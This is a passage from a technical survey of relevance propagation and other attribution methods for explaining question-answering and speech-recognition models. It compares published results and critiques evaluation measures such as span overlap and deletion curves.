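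Achtibat and colleagues used two generative models, Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7B, and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. Flan-T5 usually gives the answer directly, so they explained only its first token. Mixtral writes full sentences, so they located the answer within each sentence, made a heatmap for each token of the answer and added the heatmaps together.

They then checked how often the single most relevant token lay inside the labelled answer, and how far the tokens with positive relevance overlapped with it. The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The table shows some of the methods they compared:

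| Method | Mixtral: top token | Mixtral: overlap | Flan-T5: top token | Flan-T5: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

AttnLRP did best overall, but AtMan, which suppresses the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output, had a higher overlap than AttnLRP on Mixtral. Gradient-weighted attention matched AttnLRP's top-token accuracy on Flan-T5 but spread relevance over many other tokens.

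Lee and colleagues tested DynamicLRP on RoBERTa-large and on a version of Flan-T5-large that, like RoBERTa, picks a start and an end position. They used more than 5,800 questions for each model and included wrong answers:

| Top token lies inside | RoBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled answer | 93.70% | 95.06% |
| The model's own answer | 97.47% | 98.64% |

An explanation of a model should follow the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so it is a good sign that the second row is higher.

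Lee and colleagues compare these results with AttnLRP's 0.94 and 0.84 on Flan-T5, but the two teams measured overlap differently. Suppose the model answers "eight years", and the tokens with positive relevance are "eight", "years", "after" and "bridge", from most to least relevant. AttnLRP's measure compares all four tokens with the two in the labelled answer, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. DynamicLRP's measure compares only the two most relevant tokens with the model's own answer, so the overlap is 1.

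For longer answers, Lee and colleagues report two versions of the score. If any token within the predicted span counts as a hit, the overlap is 92.70% for RoBERTa and 89.94% for Flan-T5. If only the start and end tokens count, it falls to 80.09% and 74.86%. We can't tell from these figures whether DynamicLRP or AttnLRP explains question answering better, because both the models and the measures differ.

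### Where the answer was, and why it won

High overlap may be weak evidence of why a model chose its answer. This argument is based on an analysis of how the models work, and neither team ran an experiment that would settle it.

In an extractive model, the target score belongs to a position in the passage, so the network computes the start logit for "eight" from its final vector at "eight". Skip connections carry each word's vector up through the layers at the same position, so LRP can send much of the relevance directly back to "eight". A method that marked the predicted start and end tokens without examining the network would get a perfect score against the model's own answer.

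Suppose the start logit is 8 for "eight" and 6 for "1932". Each word's vector contributes 6 to its own logit, and the word "long" in the question adds 2 to the logit for "eight". The most relevant token for the winning logit is "eight", so the heatmap passes the test. An explanation that put all its relevance on "long" would score zero, even though "long" is the reason the model chose "eight" over "1932".

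The problem is less direct in models that generate answers, because their target score belongs to a word in the vocabulary rather than a place in the passage, so LRP still has to find that place. But a program could also find it by searching the passage for the generated words. This would nearly always work on Achtibat and colleagues' questions, since they kept only correct answers.

A baseline that marks only the answer would show how much of the score requires nothing more. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with random scores and eight other methods, but not with such a baseline. Lee and colleagues ran no other method on SQuAD.

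Results for two of the methods that Achtibat and colleagues included suggest that span overlap is an easy test. In their deletion test on film reviews with Llama 2, AtMan scored −0.20 and Grad-CAM −0.82, both worse than the −0.01 for random scores. Yet on SQuAD, both methods put their top token inside the answer more than 80% of the time. The two tests used different models, so the results are not directly comparable, but a method can apparently find answers well without being faithful on another task.

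Research on the inner workings of language models supports the same conclusion. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that a small set of attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, attend to the answer in the passage. The weights from just one of these heads can identify the sentence an answer came from. They show where the model got the answer, but earlier computation in the network must have directed the head there.

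Achtibat and colleagues call their test a measure of *plausibility*, meaning agreement with what people expect, and acknowledge that a model does not rely only on the labelled answer. Lee and colleagues say their very similar test measures faithfulness, a claim that is harder to justify.

An explanation might need to link words in the question to words in the passage to show why the model chose one answer over another. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a method that scores pairs of tokens. It applies integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer at a time, while the other layers compute their attention as usual, and then adds up each pair's results across all layers. For the bridge passage, it could score the link between "long" and "years", which a heatmap over single tokens cannot do.

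### A method that cannot see the answer

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on span overlap in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They compared AttnLRP with their own method, MACS, using Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, with passages averaging 169 tokens.

MACS uses only attention weights. For each token that the model generates, it works as follows:

1. In every layer, it finds the strongest attention that any head pays to each input token. It also shares out the attention to previously generated tokens evenly over the input.
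2. It multiplies each of these values by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so that one layer with no attention does not reduce a token's score to zero.
3. It multiplies the results across layers and standardizes the scores.

The multiplication gives higher scores to tokens that receive steady attention across layers. In a model with three layers, a token with attention of 0.3 in each layer scores 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.085. A token with attention of 0.9 in one layer and none in the others scores 0.92 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.037, although its total attention is the same.

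Lan and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They also ran deletion tests that masked up to 20% of the passage, starting with either the most or the least relevant tokens. They compared the effects on the model's perplexity, which measures how unlikely it finds a text, and on how closely its new output matched the original:

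| Method | Answer ranking (higher is better) | Perplexity gap (lower is better) | Output gap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | −0.118 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | −0.126 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | −0.021 | 0.055 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | 0.003 | −0.006 |

MACS ranked the answer's tokens slightly better than AttnLRP, though the confidence intervals overlap, and the two were about equal in the deletion tests. MACS also slowed generation less, by 23% on average compared with 53% for AttnLRP.

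The ranking scores are higher than a user could expect in practice. Each method that makes a new heatmap for every generated token was scored on whichever heatmap ranked the labelled answer best, but a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose that heatmap. AtMan makes a single heatmap for the whole output, so its score didn't benefit from this selection. This may partly explain why it did so much worse here than in Achtibat and colleagues' test.

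MACS computes its scores before the model chooses the next token and never uses the logits. Its heatmap would be the same whether the next token was "eight" or "1932", so it cannot explain why the model chose one over the other. Since MACS still matched AttnLRP at finding the answer, a good ranking on this test is not evidence that a method can explain the choice. For 97.68% of the questions, the best MACS heatmap came from a token generated before the answer. Lan and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving information in advance.

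The deletion results are a bigger problem for LRP because they are meant to measure faithfulness. AttnLRP can distinguish between possible next tokens, but that gave it no clear advantage in this experiment. The deletion tests measured whether the original output survived, and perhaps a method can do well on them just by identifying which part of the passage the model needs. A test of why the model chose one answer over another would have to track both answers, for instance in passages written to contain two plausible ones.

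### Answers that take several steps

Span overlap does not apply when the answer isn't in the passage. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give an example from the MorehopQA dataset. The question asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. According to the passage, Martha Coolidge directed the film, so the answer is 4, which does not appear in the passage.

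Models often answer such questions by writing out intermediate steps. Suppose a passage says that work on the bridge began in 1924 and that the bridge opened in 1932. The model first writes "The work lasted from 1924 to 1932" and then "It took eight years". The usual methods for generated text count only the prompt's direct influence on the answer, so they would miss the passage's influence through the model's first sentence.

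Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows the influence through the generated text. It starts with any method that scores how much each piece of earlier text influenced a new piece. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For the bridge, the direct influences might be:

| Influence on | "Began in 1924" | "Opened in 1932" | Model's first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
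| Answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Considering only direct influence, the year 1924 had nothing to do with the answer. CAGE adds the indirect route. The first sentence has an influence of 0.9 on the answer and owes half of its content to each year, so each year gains 0.45. The totals are 0.45 for 1924 and 0.55 for 1932. If the matrix *A* contains all the direct influences, the total influence over routes of every length is

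$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because text can only be influenced by what came before it.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and measured the proportion of original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. With sentence removal as the underlying method, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.262 to 0.437 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.191 to 0.442 on Qwen 3 4B. It improved 17 of 20 combinations of model and method. But the best combination reached only 0.635, and it isn't obvious that a model should rely equally on every original sentence.

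CAGE also improved every result in the deletion tests. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, it reduced the area under the deletion curve by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and a task of repeating selected facts.

The five underlying methods were three kinds of text removal or replacement, integrated gradients, and attention multiplied by integrated gradients. They did not include LRP. In principle, CAGE could use LRP too, but CAGE would discard negative relevance. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative influences become unstable when passed along a chain, because they change sign and cancel. They describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of what the network computes.

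### Answers the model already knew

A model may also answer from facts it learned in training. If its weights stored the fact that the bridge opened in 1932, it could give that answer without using the passage. Relevance scores do not directly show this, because they are assigned to the inputs and not to the weights. The words "bridge" and "opened" in the question could get high relevance because they led the model to produce the stored year.

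Token scores do seem less informative when a model has to recall a fact. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its token-attribution method, applied to Qwen3-4B, has a faithfulness score of 81.93 on SQuAD 2.0 but only 15.83 on Known 1000, a test of factual knowledge. The tasks differ in other ways, but one would expect a gap if no input token contains the fact.

Trinh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed that attribution rankings change once a model has learned a passage's contents. They also tried to use attribution scores to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages it was given. For this, they wrote 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from documents used in fine-tuning and three from documents that were not. They converted the scores of four attribution methods into labels, roughly by assuming that if a relevant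 passage had little effect on the answer, the model already knew its contents.

The labels were hardly better than guessing. The best of the four methods scored 0.52, where chance was 0.5. The methods included ContextCite and AttriBoT, but not LRP.

This shows that these scores cannot be used to determine whether a passage came from the training data. It does not quite show that they are wrong about what the model used, because the correct labels in the experiment record where each passage came from, not which source the model relied on for its answer.

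In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided this ambiguity by making only one source available at a time. They first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

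They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal vectors, to tell the two cases apart. The best probe had a macro-F1 of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and both classes count equally. A probe trained this way also reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.99 on SQuAD and WebQuestions, another question-answering dataset. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some of the result but not most of it.

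Brink and colleagues used probes rather than LRP in this experiment. The probes indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt, but not which sentence or word it came from. The method also doesn't establish what happens when both sources contain the same answer, since there is then no easy way to know which one the model used.

LRP may help here because it assigns relevance to neurons inside the network as well as to input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to find the neurons that contributed most in the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located factual knowledge. One neuron in layer 17 stood out, and it also responded strongly to other texts about cold places and winter temperatures.

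When researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that LRP can find neurons that affect an answer. But because both neurons were changed at once, the result does not show how much the answer "Arctic" depended on the first one. A few examples also cannot establish whether relevance inside the network reliably separates memory from context.

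## Has relevance propagation explained speech recognition?

Relevance propagation has only partly explained speech recognition. Researchers have applied LRP to networks that recognize spoken digits, phonemes and letters, but apparently no one has published a test of whether it faithfully explains transcripts from Whisper, wav2vec2 or language models that accept speech. Lee and colleagues have rules for nearly every step in Whisper and wav2vec2, but they tested their explanations only on images and text. The evidence for whole transcripts from current models comes from other methods.

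### Spoken digits

Recognizing a single spoken digit is a lot like classifying a film review. The network gives each of ten classes one score and chooses a class, without having to match sounds to parts of the output. In a project first published in 2018, researchers trained networks on 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits to identify either the digit or the speaker's sex. One design took the raw waveform as input and the other took a spectrogram.

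The researchers used LRP to form hypotheses about which features the networks relied on, then tested them by altering the recordings. Suppose that most of the relevance for "female" lies in one frequency band. If the network really relies on that band, changing it should often change the predicted sex, and changing other bands should matter less. This is a stricter test than asking whether a heatmap looks sensible, because the hypothesis can turn out to be wrong. However, it tests a general claim about the network, not the heatmap for any particular recording.

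Relevance can also be turned into sound, so that people can listen to an explanation instead of looking at it. In a user study, the audible explanations were easier to interpret than the visual ones, but that does not necessarily make them faithful.

Applying relevance propagation to classifiers of non-speech sounds involves the same choice of rules as applying it to image classifiers. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) describes using the epsilon rule in dense layers and dividing relevance only among positive contributions in convolutional layers. This removes weak and contradictory contributions, which makes the heatmaps sparser.

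### Phonemes and the "most explainable" model

Phoneme recognition is closer to transcription because its output is a sequence. *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explainable deep learning based speech recognition* (Bharadhwaj, 2018) applied LRP to bidirectional GRUs that recognized phonemes in TIMIT, a standard collection of read English sentences. The training set had 2,830 sentences by 357 speakers, and the test set had 160 sentences by 20 speakers.

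The gate rule from sentiment analysis, which gives all the relevance to the signal, needed no change. The target score is harder to identify. The model resembles a *transducer*, which computes phoneme probabilities for every pairing of a time step in the audio with a position in the output. A recording with 300 time steps and 30 phonemes has 9,000 pairings, each with a score for every possible phoneme. Bharadhwaj describes LRP as redistributing the model's output but doesn't specify which of these scores it starts from.

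Bharadhwaj compared sensitivity analysis with two versions of LRP, one using the epsilon rule and the other the *alpha-beta rule*. The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, then weights the two groups by α and β, which add up to 1. For example, with α = 2 and β = −1, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, the first input receives relevance 4 and the second −2.

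To test the explanations, Bharadhwaj replaced the most relevant parts of the test audio with random noise, then the next most relevant, and so on, measuring accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell most steeply under the alpha-beta rule on all five models. This is some evidence that the rule ranked the parts of the audio better than the other two methods did, since all three were tested on the same models with the same kind of noise.

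Bharadhwaj also used the test to compare the models with one another. The bidirectional GRU lost accuracy fastest under all three methods, and Bharadhwaj concluded that it was "the most explainable model". But a model may also lose accuracy quickly because it copes badly with noise. The way to separate these explanations is to replace parts of the audio in random order as well, and Bharadhwaj reports no such baseline. Invented figures show why it matters:

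| Model | Accuracy lost, most relevant first | Accuracy lost, random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 points | 55 points | 5 points |
| B | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |

Model A would score as more explainable on Bharadhwaj's test, but its relevance scores barely improve on chance. Model B loses less accuracy overall, and its relevance scores are much better at identifying the audio it needs. The GRU came first under every method, including sensitivity analysis, which is also what one would expect if it were simply more fragile.

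The paper's other main conclusion is that explainability does not reduce accuracy. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Random starting weights | Pretrained starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 32.6 | – |
| One-directional LSTM | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| One-directional GRU | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 20.5 | 18.7 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 17.2 | 16.3 |

These figures show that the bidirectional GRU was the most accurate model, but they are weak evidence about whether explanations reduce accuracy. LRP runs on a trained network without changing it, so it can't make the network less accurate.

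Finally, Bharadhwaj divided each recording into 12 equal intervals and averaged the relevance in each interval over all sentences and phonemes. For most models, the relevance peaked shortly before the middle. A similar analysis made sense for film reviews because the verdict often comes at the end. But recognizing a phoneme should depend mostly on the sound around it, wherever it occurs, and an average over all phonemes can't show whether the relevance for an "s" falls on the "s".

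### Letters in DeepSpeech

Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to full transcription. They studied Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which works in three stages:

1. It converts each frame of audio into 26 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which are numbers that summarize the shape of the frame's spectrum.
2. An LSTM network receives each frame together with the nine before it and the nine after it, and computes a probability for each of 28 symbols.
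3. A language model turns the network's output into properly formatted text.

The team explained only the second stage. They explained the probability of one symbol at one frame in terms of the 19 × 26 = 494 input numbers in the window around that frame. A heatmap can therefore show why the network favoured "e" at a certain moment, but not why "e" appears in the transcript. For example, if the language model corrected the network's "artical" to "article", the heatmap would not explain the correction.

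They compared LRP with two other methods on 360 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. Saliency maps use the absolute value of the derivative of the score with respect to each input. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing random combinations of inputs and measuring how the score changes. The three methods gave quite different pictures:

| Method | Most important coefficients | Pattern over time |
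|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The lowest and some of the highest | Later frames in the window matter more |
| LRP | The lowest ten | Later frames in the window matter more |
| SHAP | Spread evenly | Letters differ clearly from spaces |

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose one coefficient has a value of 20 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 2. The first contributes 10 to the score and the second contributes 2, so LRP ranks the first higher. A saliency map uses only the weights, so it ranks the second higher.

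SHAP's result depends on the replacement values. Markert and colleagues used median values from frames that DeepSpeech had transcribed as letters. This may explain why letters and spaces looked so different, since a silent frame has little in common with a typical letter. Choosing replacement values is the same problem as deciding what zero means for LRP.

Frames nine to fourteen of the 19-frame window had more influence than the first eight. Markert and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's memory already holds information from earlier audio, so later frames provide more new information. If so, part of the evidence for a letter reaches the network through its memory, and a heatmap restricted to the window would omit that part.

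Markert and colleagues also describe LRP incompletely, giving an epsilon rule for weighted sums but no rule for the products at the LSTM's gates. On film reviews, the choice of gate rule determined whether LRP matched leave-one-out or did no better than random deletion, so the DeepSpeech heatmaps are hard to assess without knowing which rule was used.

The team concluded that no method was clearly best but preferred LRP because it was fast and gave detailed results. They did not run a deletion test, and they acknowledged that the correct explanation is generally unknown for audio. Speed and detail are practical advantages, but neither is evidence that LRP's explanations were more faithful than those of the other two methods.

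Markert and colleagues also tried the methods on adversarial examples, recordings altered slightly to make the recognizer produce the wrong text. The attributions tended to be larger than for ordinary recordings, and with LRP and saliency maps the difference was greatest in the highest coefficients. They think this could help detect attacks. It might, but a detector only needs attributions that differ reliably between normal and altered recordings, even if they don't explain either one correctly.

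### Whole transcripts from attention

The most direct recent attempt to explain whole transcripts uses attention instead of LRP. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, introduce LEAF-X, which gives each token in a transcript a set of scores over the audio frames. The full version works as follows:

1. For each attention head in the decoder, it takes the token's attention to the audio frames. It multiplies each attention weight by the size of the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight. Attention that hardly affects the token therefore counts for less.
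2. It gives more weight to heads that focus on a few frames.
3. It combines the results across layers, following how attention passes information from one layer to the next.
4. It switches off each layer's attention to the audio in turn. The layers whose removal makes the token least likely get the most weight in the final scores.

The second step uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the attention is. If a head's attention over *T* frames has entropy *H*, the head's weight is

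$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where τ is a setting. With four frames and τ = 1, a head that attends to one frame gets a weight of 1, a head that divides its attention equally between two frames gets 0.5, and a head that attends equally to all four gets 0. This assumes that focused heads provide better explanations. A head that gathers useful evidence from a long stretch of speech would count for little.

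Ranjan and colleagues tested LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 with audiobook recordings and on Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a recognizer built around a language model, with TED talks. The deletion score measures how quickly a token becomes less likely as the top-ranked frames disappear, scaled so that lower is better. The timing score measures how far the top-ranked frames overlap with the word's position according to forced alignment, and higher is better. The results were:

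| Method | Whisper: deletion | Whisper: timing | Canary-Qwen: deletion | Canary-Qwen: timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Masking stretches of time | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
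| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

LIME alters the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, much as ContextCite does with sentences. SaCo, like LEAF-X, combines attention with gradients across layers.

The paper's headline figure is a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but the gain over the best competing method, SaCo, is much smaller. LEAF-X lowered the deletion score by about 12% on Whisper and 8% on Canary-Qwen compared with SaCo, and it did no better on timing. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of deletion scores between runs is 0.03 to 0.07 on Whisper. The gap of 0.06 between LEAF-X and SaCo is within that range, so it may reflect variation between runs.

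Of the methods compared, Transformer Attribution is the most informative about LRP because it also passes relevance backward through the attention layers. It had better deletion scores than integrated gradients and all the methods that alter the audio. This encouraging result is the closest thing to a faithfulness test of LRP on Whisper. But Transformer Attribution differs from AttnLRP and CP-LRP, and the comparison included neither. It also left out SPES, the masking method designed for this kind of model.

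The fourth step of LEAF-X takes a lot of computation, up to one extra run per layer for each token. Whisper-large-v3 has 32 decoder layers, so explaining a 30-token transcript could take 960 extra runs. That is still far fewer than SPES needs, and users can skip the step. Without it, the deletion score on Whisper rose only from 0.45 to 0.48.

### What attention leaves out

LEAF-X treats each position in the encoder's output as a moment in the recording. But the encoder mixes information from different moments before the decoder attends to its output. If a position contains information about a sound half a second earlier, attention to that position will point to the wrong part of the recording. In an extreme case, researchers found that one recognizer's encoder had learned to reverse the order of its frames.

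*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares the decoder's attention with two kinds of SPES heatmap, one over the spectrogram and one over the encoder's output. The comparison with the encoder-output heatmap tests whether attention shows which encoder positions the decoder uses. The comparison with the spectrogram heatmap also takes into account what the encoder did with the sound. As the title suggests, attention gives only part of the explanation.

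LRP could add to LEAF-X's explanations by continuing back through the encoder to the spectrogram, so it wouldn't have to assume that each encoder position represents the sound at the same moment. It would also show which frequencies mattered, while LEAF-X gives only times. It is an open question whether LRP's results would be accurate after passing through 32 encoder layers.

### Changing activations inside the recognizer

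Other researchers change a recognizer's internal activations and see how the transcript changes. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, did this with Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that uses Whisper's encoder. They generated 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice".

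When a model wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one, the team ran it again and replaced the activations of one component with those recorded for white noise. They repeated this for components throughout the encoder and decoder:

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with the expected word instead of the spoken one | 153 | 251 |
| Errors corrected by replacing activations | 136 | 176 |
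| Corrected in the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Corrected in the decoder | 126 | 147 |

Surprisingly, adding noise to the encoder could make the transcript more accurate. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder both processes sound and predicts likely words, and that these predictions can override what the speaker said. As evidence, they report that small classifiers using the last encoder layer could distinguish categories of words, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%.

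Another possible explanation for the corrections is that noise in the encoder also blurs the surrounding words, leaving the decoder with less context for its own predictions. The totals may also be inflated, because the team tried many components and appears to have counted an error as corrected if any one of them worked.

If the encoder does mix in context, a method that stops at the encoder's output might explain such errors incorrectly. For example, if Whisper writes "rice" for "lice" partly because of the earlier word "white", the method might assign all the relevance to the position of "lice", although some of the information there came from "white". LRP could start from the score for "rice" minus the score for "lice" and trace the difference back to both words in the audio. The same recordings would be a good test of whether it does so correctly.

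Glazer and colleagues also studied repetition, in which Whisper writes the same words over and over. They collected 102 recordings that tended to cause it and replaced activations with those from recordings without the problem. Changing the decoder's attention to the audio in layer 23 fixed 76% of the cases, and changing it in layer 18 fixed another 13%. Changing only one head in layer 18, out of the decoder's 640 heads that attend to the audio, stopped 78.1% of the repetitions. Changing the decoder's attention to its own text, or its feed-forward layers, had no measurable effect.

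A heatmap over the recording could not have led to this result, because it shows which sounds mattered, not which part of the network failed. LRP also assigns relevance to internal components, so it could suggest which heads to test. However, a head might have high relevance for a repeated word without causing the repetition, so changing its activations is a more direct test.

In another experiment, the team passed the output of earlier layers of Whisper's encoder directly to the decoder. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", which keeps the start of the sentence but has a fluent, made-up ending. The approach is limited because the decoder was not trained on such incomplete representations, so its output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input more than what layer 26 contains.

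Attribution and intervention can also work together. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies why audio-language models make too little use of prosody, the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech. It breaks the model's internal vector at the answer position into separate features. The target score compares two groups of answer words, such as several ways of giving one answer and several ways of giving the opposite. For logits $z$, the score is

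$$m = \log \sum_{\text{first group}} e^{z} - \log \sum_{\text{second group}} e^{z}$$

If the first group has two words, each with a logit of 2, and the second has one word with a logit of 2, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The model is then twice as likely to choose an answer from the first group as from the second. Scoring groups of words avoids having to explain one particular wording.

Each feature's attribution is its value times the derivative of the score with respect to that feature, which is the same as LRP's relevance if the score is a weighted sum of the features. The method averages these attributions over recordings of each type and subtracts one average from the other. It selects the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of the total absolute difference, then fixes their values to see how the answers change. LRP could select the features instead, as when Achtibat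 and colleagues used it to find a neuron that contributed to the answer "Arctic".

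## How to test explanations on each task

AttnLRP scored 2.50 in a deletion test on film reviews and 0.84 for overlap with the answers in SQuAD passages. SPES, the masking method that Fucci and colleagues developed for speech, scored 92.5 in a deletion test on speech recognition. These numbers can't tell us which task has the most faithful explanations. The first is an area between two curves, the second is a proportion of tokens, and the third comes from word error rates. Each task also requires its own choices:

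| | Sentiment analysis | Question answering | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test removes | Words | Words or sentences of the passage | Stretches of time or patches of the spectrogram |
| What replaces it | Nothing, a zero vector or a mask token | Nothing, a zero vector or a mask token | Silence, noise or average energy |
| Output to measure | Score of a class | Probability of the answer, or its lead over a rival | Probability of the transcript, or word error rate |
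| Ground truth | The review that each sentence came from | The position of the answer in the passage | The time of each word or phoneme |

Using the same test for every task would not fully solve the problem, because the score also depends on how a model uses its input.

### The area between two deletion curves

A deletion curve shows how a model's output changes as a test removes more of the input. A good explanation produces a large area between the curve for removing the most relevant units first and the curve for removing the least relevant first. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, call this area the symmetric relevance gain. A random ranking should score about zero, which Lan and colleagues checked by comparing two independent random orders.

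Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give an example with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. All the inputs are 1, so each input's correct relevance is its weight. Model A has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and model B has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1 at first, and then:

| Model and order | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
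|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most relevant first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, most relevant first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, least relevant first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.65 |

The area is the difference between the averages, which is 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B. Both explanations are perfect, but B's explanation scores more than twice as high because B relies mostly on one input.

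Real models differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible average fall in output was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Tasks probably differ too. A factual answer may depend on one sentence, while a transcript depends on nearly all of the speech, so even a perfect explanation of a transcript might get a small area.

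Edin and colleagues solve this by finding the highest and lowest scores that any order of removal could get on the same input, then rescaling the explanation's score between them. Models A and B then both get a perfect score. Trying every order is possible for short inputs, but even 12 words have 479 million orders. For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds orders one unit at a time and keeps only the best few.

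Ranjan and colleagues also rescaled their scores for LEAF-X, but separately for each dataset rather than by the limits of each input. LEAF-X's deletion scores of 0.45 on Whisper and 0.48 on Canary-Qwen therefore can't show which model it explains better.

### What to put in the gap

The choice of what replaces the removed input can change which explanation method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues tested this on images, removing the most relevant patches first. When they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, integrated gradients ranked first, ahead of LRP and saliency maps. When an image generator filled the gaps, LRP ranked first and integrated gradients last. Removing the least relevant patches first reversed the position of integrated gradients in both cases. The area between the curves for the two removal orders gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing patches,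 which is a good reason to use both orders.

Whether a replacement is suitable also depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, and only the one trained on heavily altered images still recognized pictures with many blank patches. People therefore can't judge a replacement just by looking at it or listening to it.

Zeroing a word in a text at least keeps the other words in their places. Replacing it with a mask token does too, but some models have no mask token. For GPT-2, Edin and colleagues had to use the end-of-text token instead. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes a test in which BERT fills each gap with a plausible word. This keeps the text natural, but if BERT replaces "dull" with "great", the test measures the effect of adding "great" as well as the effect of removing "dull". Another option is to retrain the classifier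 on texts without the most relevant words. The altered texts then resemble its training data, but the explanation was about the original classifier.

Dropping a whole sentence from a passage usually leaves grammatical text, but it moves everything after it to a new position.

In speech, every replacement for removed audio is a sound or a pause that could influence the transcription. Replacing the "h" in "heat" with silence leaves a good recording of "eat". White noise has energy at all frequencies and may resemble the hiss of an "s". Average energy, which SPES uses, is safest for recognizers trained on audio with similar gaps.

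### Measuring the change in a transcript

Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of each spectrogram in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate over the whole test set. This measures what users care about, but it is coarse. "Turn up the bedroom heat" has five words, so each wrong word adds 20 percentage points and nothing smaller registers. Suppose that removing two patches in turn has these effects:

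| Audio | Probability of "heat" | Probability of "eat" | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0% |
| First patch removed | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Both patches removed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 20% |

The first patch lowered the probability of "heat" by four times as much as the second, but only the second changed the error rate.

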